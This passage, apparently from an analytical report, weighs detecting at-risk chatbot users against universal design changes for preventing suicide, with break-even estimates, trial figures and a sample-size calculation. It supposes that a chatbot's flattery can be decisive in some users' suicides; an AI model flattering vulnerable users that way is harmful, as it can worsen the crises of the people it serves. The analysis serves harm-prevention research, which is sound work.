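| The chatbot's reply is the help, so it reaches every flagged user | 13% | 100% | 30% | 3.9% |
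| The reply is the help, and flagged users account for most cases | 60% | 100% | 30% | 18% |

The starting values probably favour detection. An e of 30% is five times the 6% that trials of suicide prevention programmes suggest. The people in the most danger may also be the hardest to reach, as was the one person at acute risk in the Sona study. If so, c is lower for cases than for flagged users in general.

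Supportive replies could strengthen the case for detection because they immediately reach everyone the model identifies as at risk, without a telephone call. If they reduced risk by 30%, few universal changes could prevent as much harm, but nobody has shown a reduction that large. If they reduced risk by 5%, a universal change would again need to reduce risk by only about 0.7% to match them.

The value of d depends on how often the chatbot's ordinary behaviour contributes to a death. If flattery is decisive in one suicide in 20 among users, and a less flattering model prevents a third of those, d is about 1.7%. At the starting values, the design change would then prevent slightly more deaths than detection. If flattery is decisive in only one suicide in 100, d is 0.3% and detection prevents clearly more. The equivalent figure may have been 35% for the change in British gas, and between 1%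 and 2% for smaller paracetamol packs. A figure near 35% is hard to believe for a chatbot, which is one influence among many in a person's life.

Measuring d directly would be difficult even for a large company. On the bell curve used earlier, a 1.6% fall in the number of people beyond the danger line requires a shift of only 0.008 standard deviations. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 250,000 people in each group to detect a shift that small. OpenAI has enough users for this, but would have to persuade enough of them to answer questions about their mental health.

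The break-even rule also leaves out false alarms, reviewers' time and the small burden that a universal change places on everyone. A change that falls short of the break-even point can still be worth making if, like withholding method information, it adds almost no burden.

### Using both

At the starting values, a company that can afford both strategies would prevent almost as many cases as the sum of their separate effects. If a universal change prevents 2% of cases and detection prevents 1.6% of those that remain, together they prevent just under 3.6%. The overlap is negligible because each strategy prevents only a small share of cases.

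A universal design change reduces the benefit of detection more when risk is concentrated among flagged users. Suppose flagged users account for 60 of every 100 cases, and a universal change prevents 10, all of them among flagged users. That leaves 50 cases among flagged users, so detection prevents 6.3 instead of 7.6. Together the two strategies prevent 16.3 cases, which is still more than either would prevent alone.

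Universal design changes and detection can also support each other. If a chatbot stops repeating the same helpline number to everyone who mentions death, users have less reason to hide how they feel, which helps detection. Detection also lets a company see whether a universal change is working. OpenAI's estimated 65% cut, for example, depends on finding the relevant conversations.

Some design changes for all users would make crises harder to detect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with relationship-seeking chatbots, by 2.5 points out of 100, so users may disclose fewer crises to a more distant chatbot. A strict limit on memory would conflict more directly with detection, because it would rule out OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Memory had no measurable effect on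 wellbeing in the trial that tested it, so OpenAI would lose an aid to detection without evidence so far that users would benefit.
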